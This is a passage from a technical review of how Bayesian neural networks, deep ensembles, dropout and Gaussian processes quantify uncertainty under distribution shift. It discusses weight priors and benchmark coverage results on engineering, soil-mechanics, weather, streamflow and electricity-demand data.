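The intervals widen with distance, as their supporters say they should, and triple in width between x = 1 and x = 10. But they widen to account for uncertainty about the slope, while the error comes from a curve that the model rules out. The missing term grows as x² while the interval grows roughly as x, so coverage keeps falling. A better sampler would not help, because the posterior in this example is already exact. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, say that overly restrictive models are liable to be "confidently wrong" for this reason.

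The natural remedy is to add the curve to the model, as a term vx² with its own prior. The modeller must then choose again how wide to make the prior. In the next table, the prior for v is a Gaussian centred on zero, and the true v is still 0.1.

| Prior standard deviation of v | Interval at x = 1, either way | Interval at x = 10, either way | Coverage at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no curve) | 2.05 | 6.2 | 12% |
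| 0.01 | 2.05 | 6.5 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 2.06 | 20 | over 99% |
| 1 | 2.18 | 74 | 97% |

The four models are nearly indistinguishable at the edge of the data, but at x = 10 their intervals differ by a factor of twelve. The training data contribute almost nothing to that difference, so someone has to decide how much curvature is plausible before seeing any data.

### What a Gaussian prior on weights assumes

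In the straight-line model each coefficient has a physical meaning, so an engineer could at least argue about a reasonable range for v. *laplax* (2025), which describes a software library for Bayesian neural networks, states that the weights of a neural network aren't interpretable and that formulating a good prior on them is therefore "virtually impossible". Researchers who infer the properties of rock or materials from measurements have the same difficulty. *Functional-prior-based approaches to Bayesian PDE-constrained inversion using physics-informed neural networks* (2026) states that simple priors on weights are hard to interpret physically and may have uncontrolled effects on the results.

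A prior on weights still implies beliefs about the plant, even if nobody chose them. The architecture determines what those beliefs are, and the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, matters most far from the data. Suppose a network has one input, one hidden layer of 100 units and no bias terms, with a prior variance of 1 on the input weights and 1/100 on the output weights. With ReLU units, about half the units are on at any input, and each of those outputs its weight times x. Before training, the network's output has a standard deviation of 0.71x, which is 7.1 at x = 10 and 71 at x = 100. With tanh units, each unit levels off at −1 or 1, so the standard deviation approaches 1 as x grows but never exceeds it.

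Training changes the predictions of ReLU and tanh networks near the data, but not their general shape far from it. ReLU predictions eventually follow straight lines, so a process that curves will diverge from them. Tanh predictions flatten out, and the disagreement between networks levels off too. This is consistent with Kahle and Zipoli's finding that eight networks of the same design all deviated from the true energy curve in nearly the same direction.

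This explanation can be tested more cleanly in the limit of infinite width, where exact inference becomes possible. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) found that with common architectures, even exact inference does not necessarily give high uncertainty away from the data. Approximate inference in ordinary networks behaved similarly. Some of the narrowness that critics attribute to approximations may therefore already be present in the exact posterior.

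### Whether more data removes the prior

If a model is right and meets certain regularity conditions, the posterior narrows around the best-fitting parameters as data accumulate, and the prior's influence vanishes. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* explains this result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which underlies statisticians' standard answer to worries about priors. Neither the sprayer example nor the curve example meets the theorem's conditions. More cool hours with the sprayers off provide no information about the spray weight, and a straight-line model cannot fit a curve, however much data it is trained on.

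Large networks may not meet the conditions even on familiar inputs, because practitioners tend to enlarge the network when they get more data. Fisher and Marzouk studied the effect of this practice. They restricted the inner layers' weights to a long list of candidate settings instead of sampling them. For each candidate, the final layer is an ordinary Bayesian linear regression with an exact solution. The forecast is a mixture of these solutions, each weighted by how well its candidate explains the data, so it has no sampling error.

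They first drew 200,000 candidates at random. When the network had only ten inputs, up to 98% of the candidates contributed noticeably to the forecast, and some predicted quite different values. They then constructed candidates that all fit the training data equally well, and increased the number of inputs, hidden units and training examples in proportion. The forecast distribution did not narrow, and its variance grew in the settings they plotted.

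Fisher and Marzouk conclude that the prior's influence on such networks probably never disappears completely, and that approximations built around one solution are overconfident. The second conclusion also supports the case against approximate inference, but removing that overconfidence would increase the prior's influence on the forecast. The experiments used random synthetic data and networks with one hidden layer, and measured spread but not coverage, so the size of the effect in a working forecaster is unknown.

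Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, examined individual weights using up to 10 million posterior draws. As they added units beyond what the task needed, the posterior distribution of each weight moved towards its prior. Their simplest example is a network that computes βx, where β is the sum of M products of two weights. When M is large, the data can determine β almost exactly while the posterior of each weight stays close to its prior. A posterior close to the prior for every weight therefore does not prove that the predictions depend on the prior, and an engineer can learn little about a forecast by inspecting the weights.

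### Three objections from physical modelling

Mouli and colleagues' experiments with neural operators favoured ensembles. They call a full Bayesian treatment of the weights "arguably unwise", partly because computationally demanding inference reduces the speed that makes neural operators attractive.

Their next reason is that uncertainty about weights does not necessarily produce uncertainty about outputs. In the example from Kobialka and colleagues, the weights vary freely while the prediction hardly changes, so a wide posterior over weights can still give a narrow prediction interval.

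They also expect the likelihood, the part of the model that links predictions to data, to be wrong. A neural operator is trained on solutions to an equation, and no setting of the network's parameters reproduces those solutions exactly. The usual Gaussian noise term has to account for the mismatch, but the mismatch has a pattern, so it doesn't behave like independent noise. In the curved example, the mismatch is negligible wherever there are data but ten times the noise at x = 10.

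Faster computers would remove only the objection about computing time. Mouli and colleagues accept part of Bayesian thinking and find it useful to imagine many solutions that all fit the data, but they doubt that a prior and likelihood written in terms of the network's weights make those solutions disagree by the right amount.

### The reply: choose better priors

Defenders of Bayesian networks can accept most of this and blame careless priors, which people can replace, but replacing the Gaussian with another simple distribution does not seem to be enough. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared Gaussian priors with three heavier-tailed kinds on image classification, using several approximate inference methods. The kind of prior had little effect on accuracy or calibration, while the inference method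 had a much larger effect.

That result seems to offer only limited support for the opposing view, that approximate inference is to blame, because the test images resembled the training images, which is where priors matter least. All the priors also treated weights as independent and centred on zero, so any of them would leave the spray weight free. Cheng and colleagues warn against concluding that priors are unimportant. Izmailov and colleagues had already tried several heavier-tailed priors under shift with accurate sampling, and none consistently matched ordinary training.

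A more thorough change is to put the prior on functions instead of weights. A Gaussian process does this by specifying how strongly the outputs at any two inputs are correlated. If the correlation fades with distance, the data reduce uncertainty only nearby, and *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) notes that uncertainty stays high elsewhere. *laplax* includes a method that imposes such a prior on a network, so an engineer who knows that demand repeats every day can specify that periodicity directly.

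A prior that stops distant data points from influencing the network's predictions also prevents it from extrapolating a relation that does continue beyond the data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* argues that good generalisation and high uncertainty on unfamiliar data conflict in this way. For the power plant, an interval as wide as the whole range of past output would be safe but nearly useless for scheduling.

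### A prior that depends on the new input

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, try to make the prior respond to the case at hand. In a standard Bayesian network, the posterior is the same whether the next day is ordinary or record-breaking. They replace the prior p(w) with one that depends on the training inputs x₁ to x_N and on the new input x*:

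log p(w | x₁, …, x_N, x*) = ∫ [Σᵢ log p(y|xᵢ,w) + log p(y|x*,w)] dy + constant

The integral runs over every possible outcome y, so the formula needs no measurement at x*. It penalises weights that make any outcome very improbable. For a yes-or-no outcome, the integral becomes a sum of two terms. This sum is log(0.5 × 0.5) for weights that predict 50% at x* and log(0.99 × 0.01) for weights that predict 99%, so the formula favours the weights that predict 50% by a factor of 25. Slavutsky and Blei intend this to raise uncertainty for inputs far from the training data, where the learned relation may no longer hold.

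For continuous outcomes, the formula is less obviously suitable. Slavutsky and Blei use a Gaussian with a variance of 1 around each prediction and average over outcomes from a fixed range, which in effect penalises the squared distance between the prediction and the middle of the range. In a straight-line model, a distant x* then restricts the slope as an extra data point would, and the spread of predictions levels off instead of growing. Any widening in a regression would have to come from elsewhere in the method, such as the second network, which they train to output a weight distribution for each new input. That distribution is an independent Gaussian for each weight in the final layer, so the method also has the limits of mean-field inference.

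Training the second network requires examples of shift, which a forecaster usually lacks. Slavutsky and Blei create them by drawing many small random samples from the training data. Most samples resemble the full record, but a few are unusual by chance. Slavutsky and Blei prove that with enough samples, at least one will come close to the unknown test distribution, provided that the test inputs fall within regions that the training data cover. The proof thus applies to a summer with more warm days than usual, but not to hours hotter than all of the plant's cool hours, because samples drawn from the cool hours cannot include them.

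They compared the method with three others that raise uncertainty according to distance from the training data. In one simulation, the true relation was a straight line with noise that grew with x, and the training data covered only the lower half of the test range. The new method had a root mean squared error of 0.068, against 0.081, 0.110 and 0.488 for the others. They reported that it was also the only one to reproduce the growing noise. In a simulated yes-or-no problem with the middle of the range missing from the training data, its calibration error was 0.011, against 0.018 to 0.099 for the others.

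The tests on real data included house prices, concrete strength and wine quality. Slavutsky and Blei divided each dataset into two clusters, then took 90% of the training data from one and 90% of the test data from the other. The new method had the lowest or nearly the lowest error on all three. Slavutsky and Blei did not report interval coverage for these tests, so the results show only how accurate the predictions were. They also did not compare the method with deep ensembles or accurate posterior sampling. A tenth of each training set came from the cluster that supplied most of the test data, so training included some examples of the test conditions.

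## Coverage tests on engineering data under increasing shift

The most direct test of a network's prediction intervals is to train it under one set of conditions, move the test cases away from those conditions in steps, and count how many outcomes still fall inside the intervals. Similar early tests used classifiers, which choose a label instead of predicting a quantity.

### Earlier tests on classifiers

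Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained classifiers on images, text and online advertisements. They tested the photograph classifiers on 16 kinds of image corruption, each at five strengths, and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy. All the methods became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption increased. Adjusting a network's confidence on held-back data kept the gap small for ordinary photographs, but the gap widened considerably under strong corruption, where deep ensembles did best. Five networks were enough for most of the ensemble's gain. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't seem to come from its larger size.

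Kompa and colleagues used the predictions from that study to calculate coverage. On ordinary handwritten digits, the 95% prediction sets from variational inference nearly always included the right digit and had 1.5 members on average. On rotated digits, the sets grew to 4.9 members but included the right digit only 71% of the time. The deep ensemble's sets grew to 2.1 members and included the right digit 52% of the time.

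Kompa and colleagues also tested intervals for physical quantities, but only on random splits. Intervals from variational inference covered between 96% and 98% of outcomes on the power-plant, concrete, building-energy, yacht and ship-turbine data. Neither study could show how coverage would change under shift, and results for classifiers are a poor guide. Even an uninformative classifier can guarantee coverage by including all ten digits in its prediction set, but a physical quantity can move outside the range of the recorded data.

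### Seven datasets and three levels of shift

In October 2026, Lawal and colleagues shifted each of these five datasets along a physical variable. They added two more, on aircraft engines and air quality, where the relation between inputs and outcome changes. The table shows the hardest test for each dataset.

| Dataset | Predicted quantity | Training conditions | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
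| Concrete | Compressive strength | Cured for up to 28 days | Cured for longer |
| Building energy | Heating load | Glazing ratio up to 25% | Glazing ratio of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Yacht | Hull resistance | Froude number (speed relative to hull length) up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 |
| Ship's gas turbine | Compressor wear | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
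| Turbofan engines | Flight cycles until failure | Compressor fault | Compressor and fan faults |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide | Before 1 December 2004 | From 1 December 2004 |

Lawal and colleagues call this level hard shift. At the mildest level, they split the cases from the training conditions at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, so the test is in distribution. The middle level, soft shift, keeps some overlap. For most of the datasets, each case goes into the training set with probability

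P(training) = 1 / (1 + e^(1.5z))

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the shift variable exceeds its average. A power-plant hour that is one standard deviation cooler than average has an 82% chance of being a training case, and one that is equally far above average has an 18% chance. The test set is therefore mostly warm hours, but the network has seen a few like them. For the turbofans, which have no such variable, the training set included a random fifth of the engines from the set with both faults.

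Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods: a mean-field Bayesian neural network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of five networks, a Gaussian process, four methods based on quantiles or boosted trees, and four kinds of conformal prediction. All the neural networks had two hidden layers. The Bayesian network, the dropout model and the ensemble predicted a noise variance as well as a mean, so they gave prediction intervals, which can fairly be compared with new observations. Lawal and colleagues chose every setting using only training-domain data, as an engineer would have to before deployment, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

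### Coverage at each level

The nominal level was 95% throughout. The figures below are averages over the seven datasets, with width as a fraction of the full range of outcomes.

| Method | In distribution | Soft shift | Worst subgroup, soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
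| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |

The three neural methods did well on familiar data, covering at least 92% of outcomes on every dataset. Under hard shift, the Bayesian network's intervals covered 54% of outcomes instead of the intended 95%. Every other family also fell short, with average coverage ranging from 40% for boosted trees to 75% for a conformal version of the Gaussian process across 11 methods, excluding a conformal method that can abstain. Nine of the 11 lost coverage consistently enough for the drop to be statistically significant. The two exceptions were the Gaussian process and its conformal version, which covered too much on some datasets and far too little on others.

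The evidence of harm under soft shift is weaker, because the losses of the four methods in the table were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The worst-subgroup figures look more alarming, and Lawal and colleagues argue that they show failures that the average hides. On the concrete, yacht and ship data, the subgroups are bands of the shift variable, so comparing them can show whether coverage falls with distance from the training data.

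But some of the gap would probably appear without any shift, because picking the lowest of several groups biases the result downward. Lawal and colleagues report that, for the conformal methods on the turbofan data, coverage in the worst subgroup was already 5 to 10 points below the average in distribution. Most methods had about the same gap under soft shift.

### Errors that outgrew the intervals

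The intervals could have failed because they did not widen, or because they widened too little. Lawal and colleagues report the size of the errors, which allows a rough check. If errors follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, a 95% interval must be 3.92 times as wide as the root mean squared error. The last column applies this rule to the errors under hard shift. All figures are fractions of the range of outcomes.

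| Method | Error in distribution | Error under hard shift | Width under hard shift | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.061 | 0.303 | 0.29 | 1.19 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.052 | 0.229 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.051 | 0.362 | 0.41 | 1.42 |
| Gaussian process | 0.044 | 0.209 | 0.56 | 0.82 |

The Bayesian network's intervals were about a quarter as wide as they needed to be, the ensemble's and dropout's about a third, and the Gaussian process's about two thirds, which ranks the four methods in the same order as their coverage. The same rule suggests that the Bayesian network's intervals were about 0.24 wide in distribution. If so, they widened by only about a fifth under shift while its errors grew fivefold. The ensemble's intervals roughly doubled in width, but its errors grew sevenfold. These figures are approximate because they average over very different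 datasets and because errors outside the training range tend to be biased in one direction.

The interval widths needed are close to or greater than the full range of outcomes. In many of these cases, the central prediction was so far off that no adjustment could have made the intervals wide enough to cover the outcomes yet narrow enough to be useful.

Lawal and colleagues also found that methods tended to lose more coverage on datasets where their error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across all 77 combinations of 11 methods and seven datasets. The median error grew 1.4-fold for the power plant, 3.6-fold for concrete, 5.6-fold for building energy, 14-fold for the ship's turbine and 70-fold for the yacht.

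The deep ensemble's interval widths still ranked its errors fairly well, so multiplying them all by the right factor might restore much of the coverage. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted to training-domain data would work under shift. It probably wouldn't, because the ensemble already covered 96% of outcomes in the training domain, so the fitted factor would be close to 1. An engineer would need some outcomes from the new conditions to find the right factor.

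### Extrapolation and conditional shift

The 11 methods averaged 46% coverage on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 81% on the two with conditional shift. The lower coverage under extrapolation may seem surprising, since extrapolation can be detected from the inputs and a conditional shift sometimes cannot.

In the building-energy data, heating load rises with the area of glass, and averaged 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre at a glazing ratio of 40%. In one run, a forest of decision trees extrapolating to that ratio predicted 22.8, the same value as at 25%, because a tree's prediction is constant beyond its last split. The Gaussian process turned back towards its prior mean and predicted 21.9. The deep ensemble predicted 24.5 because its ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines, which happened to suit these data. Hull resistance rises steeply above a Froude number of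 0.35, and no method gave usable intervals there.

On the air-quality data, coverage ranged from 71% to 92% across methods. The Gaussian process and its conformal version had the lowest coverage here, although their average coverage under hard shift was the highest. Lawal and colleagues followed some of the methods month by month in a single run. The deep ensemble's intervals covered at least 93% of outcomes in held-out hours from before December, then between 77% and 84% in each month from December to March. Testing on the earlier months would not have revealed this drop.

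Errors grew only 1.4-fold for the turbofans and twofold for air quality, much less than on most of the extrapolation datasets, so the gap between 46% and 81% doesn't establish that conditional shift is safer. A larger change in the relation between inputs and outcome could do as much damage as extrapolation, and the inputs would still look normal.

### What the benchmark leaves open

The benchmark doesn't establish which method is best. Lawal and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods' interval scores across datasets under hard shift (p = 0.63), and no method had the best score on more than two of the seven datasets. Dropout's 65% against the Bayesian network's 54% is therefore weak evidence that dropout is better. With so few datasets, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

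The networks were small, with at most 128 units per layer and 3,000 training cases. Three of the datasets came from simulators and one from towing-tank tests, and only the air-quality data came from a field deployment over time. Each dataset had only one threshold for hard shift, so the results don't show how far beyond the training range an interval remains reliable.

The results fit two of the rival explanations, approximate inference and the choice of prior. Mean-field inference had the narrowest intervals of the four methods under hard shift, as critics of approximate inference would expect. But Lawal and colleagues did not include Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so they could not show that better sampling would have helped. The Gaussian process is a partial substitute, because its inference on the 370 building-energy training cases was exact once it had fitted the kernel, the function that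 specifies how outputs at different inputs are related. Its intervals still covered only 48% of outcomes, and 8% with a different kernel, so the prior mattered a great deal, at least for that model.

### The remaining life of aircraft engines

Maintenance planners want to know how many flights an engine has left, and the engines that matter most are often wearing out in an unfamiliar way. *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (Basora, Viens and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on this problem using simulated engines run to failure under recorded flight conditions, with 33 engines for training and 21 for testing. It compared Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, three kinds of variational inference, and an ordinary network that predicts its own noise variance.

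Overall, dropout and the ensembles gave intervals that were too wide, while two of the variational methods gave intervals that were too narrow. The ordinary network, which does not estimate epistemic uncertainty, had the lowest average calibration error.

Basora and colleagues then looked at three test engines whose wear went beyond anything in the training set. The forecasts for these engines had large errors and some of the worst calibration, especially from the variational and ordinary networks. Yet all the methods gave them slightly lower uncertainty than the other engines.

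The same networks did predict high uncertainty for engines with fan faults, which had the largest errors, and their calibration on these engines was good. These engines had also been hard to predict in training, so the networks could learn how large the errors would be. When Basora and colleagues split the uncertainty for two engines into its parts, noise made up most of it, particularly in the Bayesian networks, and a noise term would not be expected to grow when a new kind of wear appears.

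Two features of the experiment may have added to the overconfidence. The wear went out of range in hidden quantities such as turbine efficiency, but the networks received only sensor readings and flight conditions, which may still have resembled the training data. Basora and colleagues also chose the training settings using a random tenth of the time windows from the same 33 engines, so they could not tell from this check whether the uncertainty was right for a new engine.

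Lawal and colleagues measured how much that second mistake can reduce coverage, using conformal methods on older simulated engine data. They first set the interval widths using engines held out of training, then set them again using random rows from all the training engines. With the simplest conformal method, this change lowered coverage of new engines from 96% to 90% overall, and from 90% to 78% in the worst band of remaining life. The new engines had the same kind of fault as the training engines, so an unfamiliar fault did not cause the loss.

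Under hard shift, with fan faults absent from training, coverage on the engine data ranged from 53% to 99% across methods. The better figures warrant some caution because Lawal and colleagues counted every engine with more than 125 cycles left as having exactly 125, which probably makes healthy engines easy to cover whatever their fault will be.

### A Bayesian network for sand under load

Results from soil mechanics are more favourable to sampled weights. Engineers test sand by compressing a cylinder of it inside a pressurised cell and recording how the stress changes, along with either the volume or the water pressure. Noor, Ramana and colleagues (2025), in *A Recursive Bayesian Neural Network for Constitutive Modeling of Sands*, trained networks to predict an entire test from its starting conditions. Each network predicts one small step of loading, then feeds that prediction back in as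 input for the next, for up to 1,040 steps.

Noor and colleagues used two simulated datasets and two laboratory datasets, and held back 21 tests. They compared a Bayesian version that used mean-field inference mainly with a deep ensemble of networks that had the same basic design and training but fixed weights. For each method, they tried 12 combinations of settings, retrained the best five, and pooled those that had scored well enough. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals before and after pooling. The single-network figures are medians over the five.

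| Dataset | One Bayesian network | One fixed-weight network | One dropout network | Pooled Bayesian | Deep ensemble | Pooled dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, steady loading | 90% | 51% | 94% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Simulated, repeated loading | 97% | 67% | 97% | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| Baskarp sand, steady loading | 90% | 53% | 94% | 97% | 87% | 97% |
| Ottawa sand, repeated loading | 97% | 94% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

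The 51% in the first row is the coverage of a single ensemble member, which has fixed weights and therefore no epistemic uncertainty. Comparing it with the 90% shows that sampling the weights is much better than ignoring uncertainty about them. A deep ensemble also accounts for that uncertainty, and the pooled ensemble covered 96% on the same data.

The Bayesian networks kept an advantage over the ensemble on individual tests. Noor and colleagues counted a method as reliable on a test if its intervals contained at least 90% of the points for each of the three measured quantities. By that standard, the pooled Bayesian networks were reliable on 19 of the 21 tests, the deep ensemble on 13 and dropout on 20. Dropout's result is less impressive because its intervals on the Ottawa sand spanned the whole range of the data. On the Baskarp sand, the ensemble was reliable on only two of six tests,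 while dropout and the Bayesian networks did about equally well with intervals of similar width.

Coverage also depended on how often the program drew new weights. Noor and colleagues kept each set of weights fixed for a whole test, so a network that was slightly too stiff at the first step stayed too stiff. When they drew new weights at every step, the lowest coverage for any measured quantity on the first simulated dataset fell from 98% to 93%, because errors that would have built up in one direction partly cancelled out and the spread became too small.

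### How far the sand tests lay outside the training data

In the first simulated dataset, the held-back tests were at the extreme pressures of 5 and 800 kilopascals. The training set included other tests at both pressures, so the held-back tests had new combinations of stiffness and friction but did not require extrapolation in pressure. In an earlier run, Noor and colleagues held back every test at these two pressures. All the models became less accurate at those pressures, and the intervals of all three uncertainty methods covered only about half of the points.

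The other datasets went further, though not by much:

- **Simulated repeated loading:** four of the six tests had a void ratio (the volume of the gaps relative to the grains) outside the training range, by about 8% of that range.
- **Baskarp sand:** all six tests were at 5 or 800 kilopascals, while the training data ran from 10 to 640. This is true extrapolation, although Noor and colleagues first rescaled the stresses with a power law of the pressure, which removed much of the difference between pressures before the network saw the data.
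- **Ottawa sand:** two of the three tests had a larger strain than any training test at the same density, but denser samples in the training data had been strained further.

The other ten tests were clearly outside the training range. The pooled Bayesian networks were reliable on eight of them and failed on two, which were their only failures. The worse failure was on a dense Baskarp sample at 5 kilopascals, where coverage of one quantity fell to 65%. The sample reached a high peak stress relative to the pressure on it, then softened sharply. The training data did not include this pattern at very low pressure.

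Eight out of ten is a good result, but ten is a small number of tests, and the hundreds of steps within each test add little independent evidence.

Accuracy probably explains the difference from Lawal and colleagues' results better than the Bayesian method does, since both teams used mean-field inference. On the Baskarp sand, the pooled Bayesian predictions still explained about 95% of the variation in the measurements, so the intervals only had to cover modest errors. In the stricter simulated split, accuracy fell and coverage dropped to about 50%, close to the Bayesian network's 54% under hard shift in the engineering benchmark.

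## Tests on weather, climate, rivers and electricity demand

Noor and colleagues could choose which soil-test pressures to hold back. Forecasters of weather, rivers and electricity demand have less choice, and they usually test a network on later years that differ little from the training years. A few studies test on rare extremes or a simulated climate much warmer than today's. Among the studies that sample the network's weights, only one, on electricity demand, reports coverage at a stated nominal level. The others compare the spread of the forecasts with their errors or score the forecasts as a whole.

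### New thunderstorms, one summer later

Fan, Gagne and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation*, tried to predict where new thunderstorms would form on the Great Plains of the United States within the next hour. Their networks used infrared satellite images of squares 48 kilometres wide to estimate the probability that a storm would start in each square. They trained the networks on 45,077 squares from June 2020, chose settings using data from July 2020 and tested on 30,221 squares from June 2021. The training and test data came from the same region and season, so any shift was mild.

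They compared an ordinary network with five sampled versions of it. The best at every lead time from 10 to 60 minutes was an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks with dropout left on. Its Brier skill score was 8% to 20% higher than the ordinary network's. (The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and the skill score is the improvement over always forecasting the average frequency.)

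A plain mean-field Bayesian network beat the ordinary network on 10-minute forecasts but did worse at longer lead times. Fan and colleagues suspect a training problem, because the Bayesian network has more parameters and took much longer to converge. They had also tuned it for the 10-minute forecasts and reused those settings at the longer lead times. They partly remedied the problem by training an ordinary network first, then centring the prior for each weight on its trained value w, with a standard deviation of 0.1|w|. Training then converged within ten passes through the data, and forecast skill rose to about the level of Monte Carlo dropout.

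That remedy probably has a drawback under extrapolation. Ordinary training would leave the weight for the power plant's unused sprayers near zero, so 0.1|w| would also be near zero, and the sprayers would have almost no effect on any sampled network's output.

These forecasts are probabilities of an event, so they have no intervals whose coverage could be measured. Fan and colleagues instead discarded the cases where the draws varied most and found that the average error of the remaining cases fell, so the uncertainty ranked the forecasts well by error.

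The networks did less well when the researchers mapped their forecasts over whole scenes. About 91% of the storm-free examples in the dataset came from squares next to a developing storm, so it had few examples of quiet, clear sky. In two scenes from June 2021, both ensembles gave poor forecasts over clear sky where no storm formed, while the ordinary network and the one with the informed prior did better. The ensemble without dropout was also more uncertain in some of those areas, which would have given a forecaster some warning. These findings are weak evidence because they come from only two scenes.

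The mix of examples causes a further problem on a map. New storms made up 58% of the dataset, because the researchers had removed many storm-free squares to balance it. Suppose storms really start in 1% of squares, and the squares of each kind otherwise look the same as in the dataset. Bayes' rule then changes a forecast of 50% to odds of

(0.01/0.99) / (0.58/0.42) ≈ 0.007

or a probability of about 0.7%. Sampling weights can't make this correction, because every sampled network learned from the same mix.

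### River flow in later years

Hydrologists often use a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes a weather record step by step and keeps an internal state that can represent slowly changing quantities such as soil moisture. In a July 2026 preprint, *Quantification of Data and Model Uncertainty for Deep Learning-based Streamflow Prediction*, Peng, Wright and colleagues trained LSTMs on hourly flow in 17 US watersheds from 2008 to 2017 and tested them on flow in the same watersheds from 2018 to 2023.

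Their forecasts combine four sources of uncertainty:

- **Rainfall:** satellites estimate rain within hours but inaccurately, so the program replaces each estimate with a distribution of what the true rainfall may have been and gives the network five of its percentiles. It fits this distribution to the river flow, so it needs no rain gauges.
- **Flow measurements:** the assumed error of the river gauge grows in proportion to the flow.
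- **Noise:** the network outputs a mixture of three skewed distributions, which allows for long tails.
- **Weights:** mean-field inference gives each weight in the final layer a Gaussian distribution, while all the other weights stay fixed.

From 20 draws of the final layer, the program generates 400 possible flows for each hour.

Sampling the weights without the noise distribution gave a CRPS up to 20% lower than the mean absolute error of a network with fixed weights. This reduction could occur without any improvement in the accuracy of the central forecast. If errors are Gaussian, putting a perfectly calibrated distribution around the same central forecast lowers the score by 29%, because the CRPS is then 1/√2 of the mean absolute error. The noise distribution alone helped more in most watersheds, and combining the two did best.

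Peng and colleagues also report a "containing ratio", the share of observations that fall within the spread of the ensemble, and treat 1 as the ideal. If the spread means the full range of 400 members, a perfectly calibrated ensemble should score 399/401, or 99.5%. With the noise distribution alone, the ratio was only about 70% in many watersheds, and adding sampled weights raised it. The low ratio suggests that the forecasts using only the noise distribution were biased or too narrow in those watersheds, even in ordinary years.

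With sampled weights alone, the ratio fell more steeply as the flow rose, and Peng and colleagues conclude that weight sampling performs poorly at high flows. But the comparison is unfair to weight sampling, because an ensemble without a noise term gives only a credible interval, which should miss more gauge readings at high flows, where the readings vary most.

*Uncertainty-Aware Flood Prediction Using Deep Neural Networks Across Multiple Watersheds* (Saberian, Samadi and colleagues, 2026) compared Markov chain sampling with Monte Carlo dropout in the southeastern United States. Dropout mainly captured uncertainty near flood peaks, whereas Markov chain sampling captured it more completely over the whole rise and fall of the river. This may be because switching off a unit removes its entire contribution to the forecast, and contributions are largest when the flow is high. The choice of prior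 strongly affected the uncertainty from Markov chain sampling. The conference abstract gives no coverage figures, so the uncertainty ranges from Markov chain sampling could still have been too wide or too narrow.

### Electricity demand in heatwaves and cold snaps

*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (Debnath and Mia, 2026) has the best coverage figures for extreme conditions. It forecasts hourly demand on the power grids of Texas, Germany, France and Great Britain, and on a large grid in the eastern United States. The network is a transformer, which weighs different parts of the input against one another in a step called attention. It samples in three ways at once, using dropout, Gaussian distributions over some of the weights, and random noise in the attention step.

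The network outputs seven percentiles of demand and makes 100 passes per forecast. Debnath and Mia trained it on data from 2015 to 2020, recalibrated the percentiles on the first half of 2021, and tested it on 2022 and 2023. To recalibrate, they adjusted each percentile so that demand in the 2021 data fell below it as often as it should. They did this once, before the test, whereas some load forecasters keep correcting their intervals as outcomes arrive.

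The table gives the coverage of 90% intervals, averaged over the five grids. The first column is for forecasts 24 hours ahead over the whole test period.

| Method | All hours | Heatwaves | Cold snaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Transformer | 90.4% | 89.6% | 90.1% |
| Fixed-weight transformer with conformal intervals | 90.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Deep ensemble of five transformers | 89.0% | 85.1% | 86.4% |
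| LSTM trained to output percentiles | 87.3% | 76.3% | 78.1% |

The Bayesian Transformer's figures are excellent, and its forecasts were also the most accurate in extreme weather. Debnath and Mia credit epistemic uncertainty, which they say widens the intervals for unfamiliar temperatures. That is hard to accept as the main reason, because the conformal method in the second row came within about one percentage point of the Bayesian Transformer without sampling any weights. Debnath and Mia also added the Bayesian Transformer's components one at a time, but they reported the effect only for ordinary test hours on one grid, so how much weight sampling contributes in a heatwave is unknown.

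The extremes were also rare rather than unprecedented. A heatwave was defined as three or more consecutive days with a maximum above the 95th percentile for that calendar month, so a heatwave in March could be cooler than an ordinary day in July. If 5% of days in the training years exceeded the threshold, the models had about 110 such days to learn from on each grid. Recalibration and conformal intervals work best in this situation because they can use past errors from similar conditions.

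Winter storm Uri, which caused widespread blackouts in Texas in February 2021, might have been a harder test, with temperatures about 8 °C below the cold-snap threshold. The Bayesian Transformer's intervals covered 88.9% of outcomes during the storm, compared with 58.3% for an ordinary LSTM. Debnath and Mia describe Uri as part of the test data, but their schedule puts that month in the period they used for recalibration and for deciding when to stop training. The blackouts also reduced the recorded load, so it was a poor measure of how much electricity people wanted.

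The deep ensemble's 89% coverage also calls for caution. As described, its distribution consists of five separate predictions with no noise term. Even if the true demand behaved exactly like a sixth prediction, it would fall between the lowest and highest of the five only two thirds of the time. To reach 89%, the networks would have to disagree unusually widely, or the intervals would need extra width that the description leaves out.

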